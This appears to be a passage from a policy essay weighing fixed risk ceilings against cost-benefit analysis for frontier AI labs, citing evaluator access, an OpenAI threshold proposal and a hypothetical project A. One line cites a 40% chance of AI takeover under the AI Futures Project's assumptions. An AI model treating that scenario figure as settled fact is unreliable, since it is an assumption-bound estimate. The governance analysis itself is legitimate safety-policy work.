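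Outside control over the risk limit would help more than a company's promise never to change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators could report a weakened limit before the company used it, but only a regulator or a binding contract could stop the company from using it.

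OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new threshold, but the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal an elaborate way of setting no limits. That criticism is harsh for a first proposal, but no company could yet use the proposal to decide whether to train a model.

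A ceiling can also block a very valuable project. If the most generous earlier estimate is right, project A gives society as a whole about $137 billion of benefits against $6.1 billion of expected harm, and a 0.5% ceiling would rule it out. In the example, the company could lower A's risk to 0.5% for $1 billion, so society would lose little if safety work is that effective. If it isn't, the ceiling could delay or prevent benefits such as new medical treatments, and people who might have lived would die. Someone confident that A's harm is finite and no larger than $1,000 billion should prefer to compare its full benefits and costs. A ceiling makes more sense when the loss could be permanent or nobody can agree on its size.

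Sometimes no available plan meets the limit. Even waiting can be too dangerous, because it may let a less careful rival go first. The AI Futures Project would relax its limit if China sped up, and under its assumptions even successful regulation leaves a 40% chance of takeover. When no plan meets the limit, the natural fallback is to choose the plan with the lowest total risk, including the risk from rivals, and to use NPV only to choose among plans that are about equally safe.
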